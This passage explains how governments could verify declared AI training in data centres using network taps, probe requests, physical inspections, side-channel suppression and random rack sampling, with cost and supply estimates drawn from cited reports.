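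*Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training* argues that checks on declared AI use would substantially slow hidden training only with at least one much stronger safeguard. One option is recomputation that reduces the capacity for hidden messages to below 0.01%. According to the article, no known prototype reaches any of its thresholds.

### Testing a tap with known traffic

Probes are useful for checking that a tap works. The tests below are inferences from how taps work, and the published designs don't specify them.

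1. The verifier sends the cluster a request that contains a long random string, using an ordinary customer account so that the operator can't easily recognise it.
2. The verifier notes when it sent the request and when the answer came back.
3. It picks the hashes that the tap recorded at about that time and requires the operator to produce the matching data.
4. The secure facility searches the data and reports whether it contains the string.

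The verifier usually can't calculate the expected hash by itself, because other customers' packets are in the same group.

| Did the endpoint answer? | Is the string in the tap's record? | Possible explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | The request crossed the tapped cable |
| Yes | No | The request took another path, the tap missed it, or a machine outside the building answered |
| No | Yes | The request arrived, but something blocked the answer |
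| No | No | The request probably never reached the tap |

The second row is the most interesting because it could reveal a front machine that answers for a distant cluster, something location checks have trouble detecting. The verifier should test the tap before accusing the operator, since an overloaded tap would give the same result.

Repeating the test makes it more sensitive. If 1% of customers' traffic takes another path, 300 randomly timed requests would all miss it only about 5% of the time.

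Taps also make leak tests more reliable. A reply that reaches the outside listener from a declared address may still have left through an undeclared link. If no tap recorded the reply, it probably left by an untapped path.

The verifier can test an interconnect limit in a similar way. It tries to send 10 MB/s between two rented jobs in different pods, over a link with a declared cap of 1 MB/s. The tap should record no more than 1 MB/s, both for the verifier's data and for the cable as a whole. If only the total exceeds the cap, the operator has exempted other traffic.

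None of these tests finds a private cable that carries only the operator's own data, because the verifier's string never crosses it.

### Inspectors, cameras and sealed perimeters

Physical inspection is the most intrusive addition, but it gives the best evidence for the completeness claim. An inspector can follow a cable by hand without sending a packet over it. A building has a limited number of openings, so if inspectors find every cable that crosses the walls and tap each one, the verifier no longer has to guess where a hidden link might lead.

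An inspection shows only how the cluster was connected on that day. Guards, cameras and tamper-evident seals have to protect the connections between visits, or the operator could add a cable after the inspectors leave. This is why Scher and Thiergart's interconnect limits depend on inspectors and cameras. *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification* likewise combines taps with physical monitoring and isolation from other networks.

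Closing off ordinary network cables still leaves side channels, which are other ways to send data, such as radio signals, sound and power cables. *Suppressing Side Channels in an Untrusted Data Center via Retrofitted Defenses* (Machine Intelligence Research Institute, 2026) considers whether a verifier could limit these channels in a data centre that the operator owns. It assumes that the operator will exploit any gap but wants to avoid being caught.

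The proposed defence combines guards, cameras, unannounced inspections, metal enclosures, filters, jamming and sensors. It aims to limit hidden communication to a few kilobits per second, which is much cheaper than trying to stop every bit. At 5 kb/s, copying a model with 70 billion parameters would take more than three years. The low-communication training described earlier needs about 21,000 times that speed for each pod.

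MIRI estimates that the parts would cost $35,000 to $150,000 for each group of eight racks, or about 0.1% to 0.5% of the price of the racks. Guards and inspections would cost extra. The estimates come from three weeks of research. MIRI recommends building a prototype and having experts attack it before anyone relies on the design.

Inspectors can't take every server apart, so they would have to choose some at random. If the operator has altered 5% of the racks, checking 60 gives about a 95% chance of finding at least one altered rack, compared with about 40% for checking ten. These figures assume that an inspector always recognises an altered device, and MIRI is unsure whether inspectors would have the advantage when hardware is hidden as well as possible.

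Sampling is good at detecting widespread cheating but is unlikely to find a single hidden link. A cluster of 100,000 chips fills about 1,400 racks at 72 chips per rack. If one rack contains a hidden transmitter, taking apart ten random racks has about a 0.7% chance of finding it. Destroying those ten would cost $40 million at MIRI's assumed price of $4 million per rack. A cable leaving the building is much easier to find than a device hidden in a server. MIRI expects that inspectors could make simple external checks on most pods.

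### Would operators and verifiers accept the equipment?

The estimated prices of the parts are low, but supply could be a bigger problem. Cankaya calculates that tapping the compute fabric of all the world's AI clusters would take about 390,000 optical switches, which connect one fibre at a time to the recorder. Manufacturers made about 10,000 in 2023, and forecasters expected them to make a little over 50,000 in 2029. Cankaya therefore suggests tapping uplinks first, then storage networks, and the compute fabric last.

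Operators also worry about reliability. Diverting even a little light can make a fibre link more likely to fail, and a broken active tap on an uplink could cut customers off. Cankaya estimates that one group of 256 GPUs can earn $100,000 per day, so the taps would need backup hardware.

Secrecy may be a harder problem. The verifier receives only hashes, but it could guess short pieces of text and check whether their hashes match. If each hash covered one token in a predictable format, the verifier could try all 200,000 or so possible tokens almost instantly. Cankaya and colleagues calculate that a verifier with one specialised chip might guess a meaningful sequence of up to about seven tokens within a month. They recommend putting at least ten tokens in each message or using one hash for a larger group of packets, and they consider the problem solved at 100 packets per hash.

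Neither side has to trust the other's chips in the gateway design. The operator can recalculate every hash from its own data and compare the results to check whether the verifier's tap is sending out secrets. The verifier has its own splitter to check whether the operator is altering the hashes on the way. Both sides would also need to watch the equipment during delivery, in case somebody swaps a tap for a fake one.

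Fast links between a company's own data centres complicate any perimeter. Cankaya and colleagues treat traffic to the company's other sites as outside traffic, so it would pass through the gateway device. This should work when the cluster is serving models, but a link that carries ordinary training data is far busier, and the verifier might have to check a sample of the traffic instead of all of it.

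With taps at both ends, the verifier can compare what leaves one building with what arrives at the other. If the records don't match, the link may end somewhere other than declared. If they do match, that is evidence that the link ends where declared, but somebody could still copy the data along the way.
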